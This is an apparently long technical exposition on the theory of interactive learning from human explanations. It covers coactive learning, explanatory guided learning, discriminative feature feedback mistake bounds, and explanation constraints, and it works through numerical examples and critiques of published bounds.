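Suppose the learner highlights two corners and two central pixels of a Colors image, and the person replaces one central pixel with a third corner. The update raises the weight of the added corner, lowers the weight of the removed pixel, and leaves all other weights unchanged. A score of 0.5 would not have identified which pixels to change.

The guarantee assumes that each returned version closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best output. In the example, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the best possible score is 1, so α is 0.5. Because the learner showed the output it rated highest, ȳ_t cannot have a higher rating under w_t. It follows that each update adds at most 4 to the squared length of w, so after T rounds its length is at most 2√T. Meanwhile, w_{T+1} · w* equals the total improvement by the person's own standard, which is at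 least α times the total regret. A product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

R_T ≤ 2‖w*‖√T / α.

For a single recurring Colors image scored by cosine similarity, ‖w*‖ is 1. With α = 0.5, the regret bound falls below T after 16 corrections, and average regret is below 0.1 after 1,600. The CGP-UCB bound for the same image, with the newer error bars, required 43 million scores. If a correction takes a minute and a score takes ten seconds, 1,600 corrections would take about 27 hours, while 43 million scores would take about 14 years.

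Part of this difference comes from the proofs. A learner that simply tried each pixel 40 times reached the same average regret after 9,200 scores, or 26 hours. But the coactive bound covers any sequence of images and any person whose ratings are linear in the features. The coactive learner also doesn't have to explore, because the person supplies the alternatives.

If she sometimes returns something worse than α requires, the shortfalls, divided by α, add to the regret. A constant shortfall in every round therefore leaves a constant average regret.

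Crossing out features is a form of coactive feedback when some useful features remain. Removing both central pixels from the mask raises its score from 0.5 to 0.71, which gives an α of 0.41. If the learner has highlighted only the three top-middle pixels, crossing them out leaves an empty mask that still scores 0, so α is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. CAIPI can still use this correction because its randomised copies push the classifier towards another rule. Teso and Kersting list coactive learning among the methods that should be made explanatory, but leave that to future work.

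A coactive learner cannot learn a preference that its features don't express. The physician may prefer an explanation because it highlights a shadow on both sides of the chest, while the learner only has features for single regions. Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017) introduced coactive critiquing, which lets the learner ask why the new version is better and add the feature that the person names. They prove an upper bound on average regret. By the argument above, the part of each improvement that depends on missing features would add to the regret in such a bound, and this addition would stop growing once the person has named them all. The learner still doesn't explain its own choices to the person.

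In a conversational bandit, the learner recommends an item, observes a reward, and sometimes asks about an attribute, such as whether the user likes news about basketball. In *Conversational Contextual Bandit*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove a smaller regret bound for this method than for LinUCB, the linear bandit that chose displays in the quiz game, though the bound still grows at about √T. Only recommendations count towards regret, so the bound leaves out the time users spend answering questions. The paper's experiments are on recommendations. For explanations, the learner could ask something like "Does this region of the lung matter for the diagnosis?", and the answer would apply to every explanation that includes the region.

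### Letting the person choose the cases

All these forms of feedback concern cases that the learner selected or that happened to arrive. If the learner selects the cases where its predictions are least certain, the physician is never asked about those where its predictions are confident but wrong. The physician then sees a series of good answers with good explanations and overestimates the classifier. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this narrative bias.

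One example of this uses 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. A classifier that had found some of the clusters kept querying points at their edges. After 140 queries, it still had not found most of the other clusters.

Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, has the person choose the examples instead of the learner. The learner summarises its whole behaviour in a global explanation, such as 5 to 30 rules taken from a decision tree. One rule for hepatitis patients predicts death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with alkaline phosphatase above 73. The person looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies a patient who contradicts it. The learner adds the patient to its training data, retrains and produces new rules.

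A random test set would also expose the missing clusters, since about one point in ten is red. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) argue that held-out data do not convey the same information as a global explanation. That seems right for correcting the model, because a low test score doesn't identify which rule to change. But a test set might be enough to warn people against misplaced trust.

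The theoretical analysis builds on a 2019 result by Dasgupta and colleagues about a teacher who can see all of a learner's predictions. Let X be the set of possible cases, H the set of classifiers that the learner might choose from, and S(h*) a smallest set of examples that identifies the correct classifier h*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the teacher finishes after at most |S(h*)| log₂(2|X|) rounds, with an expected number of examples of at most

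(1 + |S(h*)| log₂(2|X|)) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

After that, any learner that fits the examples predicts perfectly.

No person can inspect every prediction, so Popordanoska and colleagues let the teacher see only the global explanation. The bound keeps its form, but the set G of possible explanations replaces H, and the teacher needs only enough examples to identify the correct explanation. G is usually smaller than H, so the bound improves, but the accuracy guarantee is weaker. If a global explanation can disagree with its classifier on up to a fraction ρ of cases, the final classifier may be wrong on up to 2ρ, because the learned classifier and the correct classifier can each differ from their explanations by up to ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the guarantee allows an error of 20%.

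On the data with the red clusters, the bound on examples is too loose to be useful. Suppose the explanation only has to say which of the 25 grid positions are red. There are 2²⁵ possibilities, and one example per position is enough to identify the right one. With 1,041 points and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,600 examples, more than five times the number of points. The theorem also assumes an ideal teacher who knows the correct explanation, notices every disagreement with it, and adds examples according to a prescribed random rule, so it doesn't describe a physician who picks the most suspicious rule.

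In the experiments, a program that knew all the labels acted as the supervisor and looked for mistakes in the worst rules. Scores are F1, here an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, averaged over 100 rounds. On the red clusters, guided learning scored 0.70, while the better of two active learners scored 0.55. Guided learning was best or tied for best on eight of 15 real datasets. When Popordanoska and colleagues planted clusters of hidden errors in the same datasets, which should have suited the method, it was best or tied on only seven. On the banknote data with planted errors, it scored 0.77, while an active learner scored 0.85.

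Popordanoska and colleagues also report much lower narrative bias for guided learning, measured as F1 on the selected cases minus F1 on the test set. But the simulated supervisor selects cases that the classifier gets wrong, so F1 on those cases is close to zero. On many of the datasets, the reported bias is therefore just the negative of the test-set F1. They point out that the number has a different meaning for their method. Their experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether a physician who reads 30 rules would judge the classifier more accurately than one who sees 100 explained cases.

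## How many mistakes remain when the teacher names a distinguishing feature?

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that classifies with a list of if-then rules and a teacher who names one feature with each correction. The paper proves a bound on the total number of mistakes the learner makes. Nobody has proved how many crossed-out streaks a neural network needs before it stops making mistakes.

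The learner justifies each label with an earlier case, and the teacher responds only when the label is wrong. She then gives the right label and names a feature that the new case has but the earlier case lacks. For example, if the learner labels a zebra as a horse because it resembles an earlier horse, the teacher answers that it is a zebra and, unlike the horse, has stripes. Features can also be negative, such as "has no backbone".

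Most earlier work on feature feedback asked people for features that predict a label, such as the word "filibuster" in an article about politics. Stripes are a poor predictor of zebras because many other animals have them, but they distinguish zebras from horses. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, suggest that people may find it easier to compare two concrete cases reliably than to think of features that predict a whole class.

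### The component model

A feature that separates two cases may mislead the learner about others. In another example from Dasgupta and colleagues, the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher answers "fish, because it lives in water". "Smaller than a dog" would also separate the seahorse from the horse, but a learner that took it as a general difference between fish and mammals would stop treating mice as mammals.

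The component model rules out such answers. It assumes that the cases fall into m groups, called components, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All cases in a component have the same label, though several components can share a label. For any two components with different labels, some feature holds for every case in one and for no case in the other. The teacher must name such a feature. "Lives in water" qualifies even though whales are mammals, because it only has to separate the seahorse's component from the horse's. The learner doesn't know the components in advance.

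A decision tree with m leaves fits the model, with one component per leaf. The feature that separates two leaves is the test where their paths diverge. Any labelling fits if every two cases differ in some feature, because each case can be its own component. But then m is the number of cases, so a bound that depends on m is useless.

### The algorithm and its mistakes

Dasgupta and colleagues' learner keeps its first labelled case as a default answer and builds a list of rules, each with a label and a past case as its example. If a new case fits a rule, the learner gives that rule's label and example. If the label is wrong, the learner adds the opposite of the feature the teacher names to the rule's conditions. If no rule fits, the learner gives the default answer. If the default is wrong, it starts a new rule with the teacher's feature as the only condition.

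Here is a made-up run with three components (horses, zebras and tigers), in which the first animal was a horse.

| New animal | Learner's answer | Teacher's correction | Rules afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra | Horse, like the first horse | Zebra, has stripes | Stripes → zebra |
| Tiger | Zebra, like the first zebra | Tiger, eats meat | Stripes and doesn't eat meat → zebra |
| Another tiger | Horse, like the first horse | Tiger, eats meat | The zebra rule, and eats meat → tiger |

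After three mistakes, the learner classifies all three kinds of animal correctly. It gets tigers wrong twice because the first correction only narrows the zebra rule and doesn't start a rule for tigers.

Every mistake adds one condition to the list, so the number of mistakes equals the number of conditions. Each condition in a rule holds for every case in the component that the rule's example came from. Later cases from that component therefore always fit the rule and never start a second one, so there are at most m rules. When a case from another component wrongly fits a rule, the new condition excludes that entire component. A rule starts with one condition and can gain at most m − 1 more, one for each other component. With at most m rules of at most m conditions each, the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

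This bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can even be infinite, because the learner only uses features that the teacher has named. If the teacher names only q different features, the bound falls to qm. With 20 components and five features, the bound is 100 mistakes instead of 400.

The algorithm makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes in the worst case, so its upper bound of m² can't be improved much. Dasgupta and Sabato later proved that every algorithm makes on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case. In their argument, each pair of components has two features that could separate it, and a coin toss decides which one does. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each correction reveals the result of only one toss. But the constants in the lower and upper bounds differ widely. With 20 components, they show that some teacher forces about 24 mistakes on average, while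 the upper bound is 400.

Naming features also reduces the computation needed for learning. Under standard assumptions, concepts of the form "A and B, or C and D" are intractable to learn from labels alone, but the algorithm above learns a version of them quickly and with little code.

Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the method on a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, described by 21 yes-or-no features. A program played the teacher and picked a distinguishing feature at random. In the one run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes before it converged. Its final list had eight rules and a default with a different label, so there were at least nine components, and the bound on mistakes was at least 81.

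A person would probably have chosen better features than the program did. When the learner mistook a termite for something like a worm, the program named "six legs". The learner then limited the worm's rule to animals without six legs. This excluded the lobster, which is in the same class as the worm in this dataset, so the learner needed a separate rule for it. That rule caused two more mistakes, on a honeybee and a flea.

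### When the teacher makes errors

The bound of m² assumes that every correction fits the components. Dasgupta and Sabato allow exceptions, where the teacher's label or feature does not fit. An exception can be an error by the teacher or an unusual case, such as a penguin, a platypus, or a physician's patient with a rare disease that the available measurements can't identify.

Making each exception its own component can require a huge number of components. Suppose there are d possible findings and every patient is healthy, so that one component covers everyone. Now a physician labels one patient with no findings as sick. A patient with only a fever differs from the sick patient only in fever, and a patient with only a cough differs only in cough. No single feature separates both of them from the sick patient, so they cannot share a component. The d patients with exactly one finding therefore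 need d components, and the exception needs another. With 100 findings, one odd label raises m from 1 to 101 and the bound from 1 to 10,201. The bound depends on the number of features again, and there is no bound if that number is infinite.

Dasgupta and Sabato therefore changed the algorithm. Their learner adds a condition to a rule only after enough cases have supported it, and deletes rules that have attracted too many conflicting corrections. If there are at most k exceptions, and at most s of them can produce the same feature against the same example, it makes at most

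(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. For m = 5 and k = 10, this is 300 if the exceptions all produce different features (s = 1) and 840 if they can all produce the same one (s = 10).

Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that a simpler change works better. The learner adds every condition immediately, as in the original algorithm, but starts new rules without any conditions and deletes a rule once it has m conditions. A rule unaffected by exceptions never gets that long, because it needs at most one condition for each of the other m − 1 components. An exception can start a bad rule or spoil a good one, but not both, so there are at most m + k rules, and the learner deletes at most k of them. Sabato's theorem gives a bound of

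m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes, which is 70 for m = 5 and k = 10.

The proof seems to leave out the mistakes that start new rules. With two components and one exception, the formula gives 4, but the learner can make five mistakes. The exception, which has a third label, starts a rule (one mistake). A case from each component then contradicts the rule, and the learner deletes it (two more). The learner still has to start and then narrow a rule for the component that the default doesn't cover (another two). Counting the missing mistakes changes the bound to m(m − 1) + (m + 1)k, or 80 in the example with ten exceptions. This is still linear in k, whereas the 2020 bound was quadratic.

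The learner must know m to decide when to delete a rule. Sabato also gives a version that doesn't need m, with a bound of 32U log²(8U), where U is the original bound. This grows only slightly faster than U, but the constants are large. For U = 70, the new bound is about 90,000 with natural logarithms.

In all these bounds, one exception can cause about m further mistakes. If every component has its own label, another algorithm reduces this to a constant number, with at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k expected mistakes. When a case fits no rule, the learner can tell from its true label which rule should have covered it, and can remove one bad condition instead of discarding the whole rule. For five components and ten exceptions, this bound is 100, which is no improvement. For 50 components and 500 exceptions, it is 7,900 instead of 27,450. It is an open question whether the number of mistakes per exception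 can also be constant when components share labels.

A lower rate of mistakes is possible if cases arrive at random from one population. Suppose 1% of cases are exceptions and there are five components. For the algorithm that deletes rules of length m, the bound on the rate of mistakes approaches 5%. Sabato describes another method whose rate approaches 1%, the same as the rate of exceptions. It first collects features from the teacher, then gathers labelled cases and searches for the list of rules over those features that fits them best. The search isn't efficient, and no one has yet found a fast algorithm with the same guarantee.

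### Measuring how hard a teacher is to learn from

The component model describes only one kind of teacher. Bar Oz and colleagues define a teacher more generally as two functions, one that labels every case and one that names a feature for every pair of cases with different labels. A problem consists of a set of possible teachers, called a teacher class, and at least one labelled case that the learner has already seen. Bar Oz and colleagues ask how many mistakes the best learner makes on a given class.

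Their answer is a number called DFFdim, which they define with a tree. The tree is like a game tree in which the learner's opponent makes every answer wrong. The root contains the first case and has one branch for each answer the learner could give, where an answer is a past case with its label. Each branch leads to a correct label that differs from the learner's, a distinguishing feature, and the next case. The tree continues this way, and all its paths have the same length. A teacher class shatters the tree if, for every path, some teacher in the class would have given all the responses along it. DFFdim is the height of the tallest tree that the class shatters.

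The opponent can force a deterministic learner to make a mistake at every level of the tree by following the branches that match the learner's answers, so no such learner can guarantee fewer than DFFdim mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues also give a learner that never makes more than DFFdim mistakes. For each possible answer, it computes the largest DFFdim that could remain if that answer were wrong, then picks the answer with the smallest value. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one. If no answer guaranteed a reduction, the trees that remain after each answer could be joined under the current case into a shattered tree one level taller than DFFdim allows.

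The Littlestone dimension, which gives the best mistake bound for learning from labels alone, is also defined using a tree, but that tree doesn't have to record the learner's answers. The tree here does, because the teacher may name a different feature if the learner gives a different example. The optimal learner is mainly useful in proofs, since it has to compute the dimension of many sets of teachers before every prediction.

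Bar Oz and colleagues find the dimension exactly for some classes. In a relaxed version of the component model, no single feature has to separate two groups. R conjunctions, each of up to M features, define the labelled groups, and every other case gets a default label. The dimension is at most RM, and some classes reach this bound. For example, if three diseases each require four findings and everyone else is healthy, the best learner makes at most 12 mistakes.

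### One mistake instead of infinitely many

Naming a distinguishing feature can limit the learner to one mistake when it could otherwise make any number. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a class with infinitely many yes-or-no features, where the label always equals one of them. For example, a patient is sick exactly when one particular finding is present, but the learner doesn't know which. It has seen one healthy patient with no findings and one sick patient with all of them.

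The learner calls every new patient healthy and points to the healthy patient with no findings. The first time this prediction is wrong, the physician names the finding that makes the new patient sick. The learner now knows the whole rule and never makes another mistake, so DFFdim is 1.

A learner that receives only labels can be wrong in every round. An opponent shows it a patient who has infinitely many of the findings still under consideration and lacks infinitely many others. After the learner answers "sick" or "healthy", the opponent declares the opposite label correct. Infinitely many findings remain possible, so the opponent can do the same with the next patient. With only 1,024 possible findings, the same strategy forces ten mistakes.

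The result depends on how the physician chooses the feature. The new patient may have thousands of findings that the healthy patient lacks, and every physician in this class names the one that determines the diagnosis. If she could name any of these findings, her answer would be true but wouldn't help, because the learner can find them itself by comparing the two patients.

Bar Oz and colleagues prove that feature feedback may not reduce mistakes at all. They turn any label-only problem into one with feature feedback by having the teacher name a feature that only the current case has, such as "this is patient 412". The best mistake bound stays the same, because a distinguishing feature helps only as much as it reveals about other cases.

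### Why errors can cost so much

Bar Oz and colleagues also studied teachers who deviate from the protocol in up to k rounds. Their algorithm needs very little machinery. Let d be the DFFdim of the class. The algorithm runs the optimal learner and restarts it whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes. With correct feedback the learner would have made at most d, so there must have been at least one exception since the last start. The algorithm therefore restarts at most k times, and after the last restart it makes at most d more mistakes. The total is at most

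k(d + 1) + d = (k + 1)d + k,

which is 230 for d = 20 and k = 10. The same argument works for many other interactive protocols.

Restarting looks wasteful because the learner throws away everything it has learned, including the correct feedback. In label-only learning, algorithms can do much better. For a Littlestone dimension of d and k wrong labels, the best bound is k plus a term of order √(kd) + d. With all constants set to 1, that is about 44 in the example. But for feature feedback, Bar Oz and colleagues found classes with a DFFdim of at most d for which every learner, including randomised ones, makes at least

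(k + 1)d − k − 2

mistakes on average in the worst case. This is 208 for d = 20 and k = 10, so restarting is close to optimal for these classes. The bound requires d ≥ 2, k ≥ 1 and at least 4(k + 1)d rounds, here 880. The opponent may adapt to the learner's earlier answers but has to fix its response before the learner's current one.

To construct these classes, Bar Oz and colleagues use secret sharing, a method from cryptography that splits a secret into parts so that a set number of them reveals it and any fewer reveal nothing. For example, to split the secret 3 so that two parts are needed to recover it, we can use the line 3 + 2x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and compute with remainders after division by 7. The parts are points on the line, which has the value 5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The first point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it can have any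 value from 0 to 6 at x = 0, but the two points together determine the line and therefore the secret. To require d parts, we replace the line with a polynomial of degree d − 1.

In the constructed classes, the secret encodes the labels of all the cases, which otherwise follow no pattern. Each earlier case has its own polynomial. Suppose the learner labels a new case 1, pointing to an earlier case whose label is 1, and the right answer is 0. The teacher's feature then contains one point on the earlier case's polynomial. After enough mistakes with the same earlier case, the learner can compute the secret from these points and make no more mistakes. Until then, both labels remain possible for each new case, and the learner can do no better than guess. Combining points from different earlier cases doesn't help, because they lie on different polynomials.

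An exception can give an earlier case the label 1 when its true label is 0. The polynomial of such a case contains a fake secret, which the learner can't detect until it has collected enough points to compute the secret. Relying only on the cases it knew at the start would avoid this problem, but corrections against those cases contain no points. In a class with a dimension of at most 20, the learner needs 19 points to recover a secret. Ten exceptions make it collect ten fake secrets before the real one, which takes 11 × 19 = 209 mistakes, one more than the bound.

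This rules out a general no-regret algorithm. Regret here is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond the k exceptions, which are the rounds in which the best teacher in the class may disagree with the feedback. For d = 20, 80,000 rounds and 999 exceptions, the learner makes at least 18,999 mistakes, so its regret is at least 18,000, or 0.225 per round. If the number of exceptions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, regret per round stays at that level indefinitely. The same argument works for every d of at least 3. In label-only learning, by contrast, a finite Littlestone dimension guarantees that a no-regret algorithm exists.

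In the constructed classes, a learner given only labels has no finite mistake bound even if every label is correct, so this result doesn't show that naming features makes a learner more vulnerable than labels alone. Errors lead to so many mistakes in these classes because the learner depends entirely on the features. The regret bound for scores is consistent with the result because it assumes that errors in the scores average out, whereas here an opponent places the errors where they do the most damage.

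Explanations based on points on a polynomial are unrealistic, and some other teacher classes tolerate errors far better. If the features are useless, the label-only bound applies, and there is a no-regret algorithm. In the component model, d is of order m², so Sabato's bound of about m mistakes per exception corresponds to √d, while restarting leads to about d. Two classes with the same DFFdim can therefore differ greatly in how well they tolerate errors, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which property of a class explains the difference.

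### The claim to be first

ExpLearn was not literally the first algorithm with guarantees for learning from explanations, although Behrens and colleagues claim it was. The mistake bound of Dasgupta and colleagues is three years older, and the extension to teachers who make errors also came before ExpLearn. Dasgupta and Sabato also cite theoretical studies from 2017 and 2019 in which features that predict a label reduced the number of examples a learner needs. Behrens and colleagues cite none of this work. They compare ExpLearn with explanatory interactive learning and self-explaining neural networks, and their claim makes more sense within that narrower literature.

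It could also hold for guarantees on the quality of the explanations themselves, when a person gives only scores. The bounds for discriminative feature feedback count only wrong labels, so a learner could justify every correct diagnosis by pointing to a patient with an unrelated illness and still be counted as making no mistakes. In ExpLearn, such explanations would add to the regret. ExpLearn's theorem also covers several types of explanation, whereas the learner of Dasgupta and colleagues can only point to a past case.

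## When do explanations reduce the number of labels needed?

The mistake bound of Dasgupta and colleagues holds for any sequence of cases. If cases are drawn at random from one population, we can also ask how many labels a learner needs, and whether explanations can replace some of them. Teso and colleagues claim in their survey that a few explanations are often as useful as many labels. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, work out when this is true. In their analysis, explanations reduce the number of labels needed by ruling out models that the labels would otherwise have to rule out.

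### Explanations as constraints

In this framework, a fixed procedure computes an explanation g(h, x) from a model h and a case x, such as the input gradient, which measures the model's sensitivity to each feature. Before training, a person specifies the set C(x) of acceptable explanations for that case. For the lung scan, C(x) could contain every gradient that is zero on the streak's pixels. For a list of symptoms, it could contain every gradient that is larger for fever than for rash.

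An explanation loss φ(h, x) measures how badly a model h violates the constraint on one case x. It is never negative, and it is 0 if the model satisfies the constraint. The expected explanation loss is the average of φ over the population. The goal is to keep only models whose expected explanation loss is at most a tolerance τ, and then use the labels to choose among them.

Since a person can comment on only a limited number of cases, k, the learner has to estimate the expected explanation loss from those. Pukdee and colleagues call a class of models EPAC learnable (for "explanation probably approximately correct") if, for every τ > 0 and every failure probability δ, a finite number of explained cases is enough to find a model whose expected explanation loss is within τ of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition doesn't require the model to be accurate. For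 example, a model that predicts "healthy" for every patient has a gradient of zero everywhere, so it satisfies the streak constraint perfectly.

The value of k explained cases depends on how well the constraint generalizes to new cases. For example, a program can check "ignore the margin of the image" on any scan. But streaks appear in different places, so a person has to mark them on each scan, and 100 marked scans help with the next one only if some feature of a scan predicts where its streak is. Simple constraints generally need fewer explained cases.

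### How flexible is the class that remains?

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure chance. Toss a coin for each of n patients, write +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and find the model in the class whose outputs match the tosses best. The complexity is the average quality of this match:

R_n(F) = E[ sup_{h∈F} (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ],

where σ_i is the toss for patient i and E averages over tosses and patients. If models output +1 or −1, a class that can reproduce any sequence of tosses has a complexity of 1, and a good fit to real labels is then no evidence that the model will work on new patients. A single model has a complexity of 0 because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average. The class that contains just "everyone is sick" and "everyone is healthy" has a complexity of about 0.08 for 100 patients, since one of the two always matches the majority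 of the tosses.

Suppose the learner has n labelled cases and k explained ones. Among the models whose average explanation loss on the k cases is at most τ, it picks the model h with the fewest errors on the n labels. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h) ≤ err(h*_{τ−ε}) + 2R_n(H_{τ+ε}) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

ε = 2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k)).

Here H_τ is the set of models in the full class H with an expected explanation loss of at most τ, h*_τ is the most accurate model in H_τ, and G is the set of explanation losses that models in H can produce. The standard bound for learning from labels alone has nearly the same form, with H and its best model h* in place of H_τ and h*_τ.

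Explained cases don't need labels, and they reduce ε, the uncertainty about which models satisfy the constraint. Labels reduce the last two terms of the error bound, while good explanations reduce only the complexity term. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.09 no matter how good the explanations are.

### A linear model whose direction is roughly known

A linear model computes w · x, so its gradient is w for every patient. Suppose a person knows the direction of the correct weights to within an angle τ. If w has a length of at most B and the patients' features are spread uniformly over a unit sphere in d dimensions, then

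R_n(H_τ) ≤ (B/√n) · (p sin τ + (1 − p)/2), with p = erf(√(d/2) · sin τ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Without the constraint, the bound is B/√n.

When τ = 0.1 radian (about six degrees), the factor in the larger brackets is 0.10 in 1,000 dimensions. The complexity term is proportional to 1/√n, so the learner needs about 100 times fewer labels to reach the same value. In 10 dimensions the factor is 0.40, which means about six times fewer labels. This understates the saving, because an exact formula that Pukdee and colleagues also give puts the factor at about 0.18, which means about 30 times fewer.

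The constraint works because it stops the model from fitting the coin tosses. An unconstrained model fits them best by pointing its weights along the sum of σ_i x_i. In 1,000 dimensions, this sum is nearly perpendicular to the correct direction, so a model that can turn only 0.1 radian towards it achieves about sin 0.1, or 10%, of the unconstrained model's fit. Knowing a direction to within 0.1 radian takes much more information in 1,000 dimensions than in 10, and a physician who could specify 1,000 weights that precisely would have little need for the learner. In 10 dimensions, about one direction in eight billion is that close to the correct one, compared with fewer than one in 10^1000 in 1,000 dimensions.

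The saving in the total number of labels is smaller than 100. Suppose B = 10, δ = 0.05, and the error may exceed that of the best model by at most 0.2. The bound then requires about 12,900 labels without the constraint and 620 with it, or 21 times fewer. Even with the exact direction it would require about 220. (The theorem counts wrong labels, while a linear model outputs a number, so the constants in a strict version would differ somewhat.)

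These figures assume that ε is negligible. For this constraint, the formula gives an ε of about 4.6/√k, so with τ = 0.1, τ − ε is positive only when there are more than 2,100 explained cases. This requirement is a weakness of the general proof, since a linear model has the same gradient everywhere and a single explained case is enough.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of the form

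h(x) = Σ_{j=1}^{m} w_j max(0, u_j · x),

where each u_j has length 1 and the absolute values of the weights w_j add up to at most B. If the gradient must stay within τ of the correct network's gradient, the complexity is at most 3τmC/√n, where C limits the typical size of an input. The standard bound is 2BC/√n. The constraint therefore improves the bound if

τ < 2B/(3m),

which is two thirds of the average weight per node when the weights use up the whole of B. With 10 nodes and B = 10, the threshold is 0.67. A tolerance of 0.1 would reduce the labels needed for the complexity term by a factor of 44.

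The proof relies on each node being switched off on one side of a boundary and adding w_j u_j to the gradient on the other. Suppose the learner's network has a node whose boundary matches none of the correct network's boundaries. In some region of inputs, this node alone accounts for the difference between the two gradients, so its weight can't exceed τ. Each of the learner's remaining nodes must share a boundary with a node in the correct network and have nearly the same weight as that node.

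This argument works only if there are inputs in every region the boundaries create, and two networks with 10 nodes each can create about a million regions. The constraint must also hold for practically every input, which Pukdee and colleagues ensure by making the explanation loss infinite wherever the gradients differ by more than τ. But the general theorem requires bounded losses, so it doesn't give a number of explained cases that would be enough to establish this constraint.

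### When the constraint excludes the right model

Suppose two findings determine a diagnosis and the first should count three times as much as the second. A physician knows both matter but tells the learner to weight them equally. The direction of her weights is off by 0.46 radian. If the learner must stay within 0.1 radian of that direction, the closest model it can choose is still 0.36 radian from the correct one. When patients are spread evenly in all directions, two linear rules disagree on a share of patients equal to the angle between them divided by π. The learner will therefore misdiagnose at least about 12% of patients, however many labels it gets.

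A tolerance of 0.5 would keep the correct rule, but in the 1,000-dimensional example it would reduce the labels needed for the complexity term by a factor of only about four. The theorem allows for imperfect explanations by comparing the learner with the best model that satisfies the constraint, so a bad constraint makes the first term larger.

Pukdee and colleagues measure how good a constraint is by adding the reduction in complexity to the change in the lowest achievable error. As labels accumulate, the reduction in complexity shrinks to zero because the complexities of both classes do. They write that the change in error vanishes too, but that holds only if the constraint keeps a model as accurate as the best one. In the example, a loss of 12 percentage points remains.

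A correct explanation can also count as harmful under the bound. Suppose a classifier that uses the streak is right 95% of the time at the hospital that supplies the data, and the best one that ignores it is right 90% of the time. The theorem measures error on patients from that same hospital, so forbidding the streak raises the lowest achievable error by five points. At another hospital, the streak may be uninformative. The theory covers using explanations to save labels, but the physician wanted to get rid of the streak because the classifier might fail elsewhere.

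### Experiments with constraints

The most direct way to use a constraint is to add the explanation loss to the training loss as a penalty, much as Ross and colleagues did with marked pixels. This makes training slow when the explanation is a gradient. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, a training step on the explanation loss took 2.5 times as long as a step on the labels. They propose alternating between two models instead. The first satisfies the constraint while staying close to the current classifier's predictions on unlabelled cases. The second learns from the labels and the first model's predictions, and becomes the new classifier.

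The first tests used artificial regression problems with 100 features, 20 explained cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The explanations were the exact gradients of the function to be learned. When that function was linear, the gradients determined it up to a constant, and both methods that used them did much better than learning from labels alone. When it was a network with 10 hidden nodes, the alternating method was the most accurate with few labels. With more labels, self-training, which uses unlabelled cases but no explanations, caught up.

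In these tests, networks trained with the direct penalty matched the correct gradients less well on new cases than networks trained with the alternating method, and the direct penalty did poorly when the gradients were very noisy. The alternating method's advantage shrank as the number of features grew, although the linear theorem predicts a larger benefit in higher dimensions. The theorem assumes the learner has satisfied the constraint, whereas the learner in the experiment had to learn a gradient with many components from 20 examples.

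Pukdee and colleagues also used two text datasets, from YouTube and Yelp, with 150 explained and 500 unlabelled cases. Here the explanations were approximate gradients of a simple hand-written rule, such as one that treats the word "delicious" in a Yelp review as a sign of approval. Averaged over 40 runs, the alternating method was more accurate than the others for most numbers of labels, though the paper shows the accuracies only as curves. The results suggest that even a crude explanation can help, but nobody in these experiments gave feedback on a model's explanations.

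### Highlighting the relevant features

People rarely know gradients, but they can often point to the words or objects that matter. *Learning with feature feedback* (Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017) studies readers who label a document and highlight a few words that indicate its class. In the paper's first model, each document is a mixture of T topics, some of which predict one of K classes. If a document about elections and football is labeled "politics", the label doesn't show which topic is responsible. The paper proves that even with two classes, it is NP-hard to find any assignment of classes to topics that could have produced the labels.

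Highlighted words make the problem easy because the learner can look up which topics they belong to and count how often each topic occurs with each class. If the predictive topics are equally common, it needs on the order of |P| ln(TK) labelled documents, where |P| is the number of predictive topics. This assumes that readers neither systematically avoid a topic nor repeatedly highlight misleading ones.

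The proof's constants are large. One dataset in the experiments consists of newsgroup posts, with 200 topics and 20 classes. For the experimental settings and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 680 highlights per topic. With 20 predictive topics, that is about 13,500 documents, more than the 11,293 in the training set. But in the experiments, the learner assigned a class to a topic after two highlights.

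Their second model is a linear classifier. Training normally penalises all large weights equally, but here the learner divides the penalty by a factor c for each highlighted feature. Split a document x into its relevant features x_R and the rest, x_o. If readers have highlighted every relevant feature, the complexity is at most

‖w*‖ · max_x √(‖x_o‖²/c + ‖x_R‖²) · √(2/n),

where w* is the correct classifier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, all features are equally large, and c = 20. The learner then needs about 17 times fewer labels for the same complexity term.

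The saving depends heavily on readers highlighting every relevant feature. If they find only five of the ten relevant features and all ten have equal weight, the same proof method gives a saving of 1.7 instead of 17. The penalty still shrinks the other five weights, and the bound has to allow for a classifier that relies on them.

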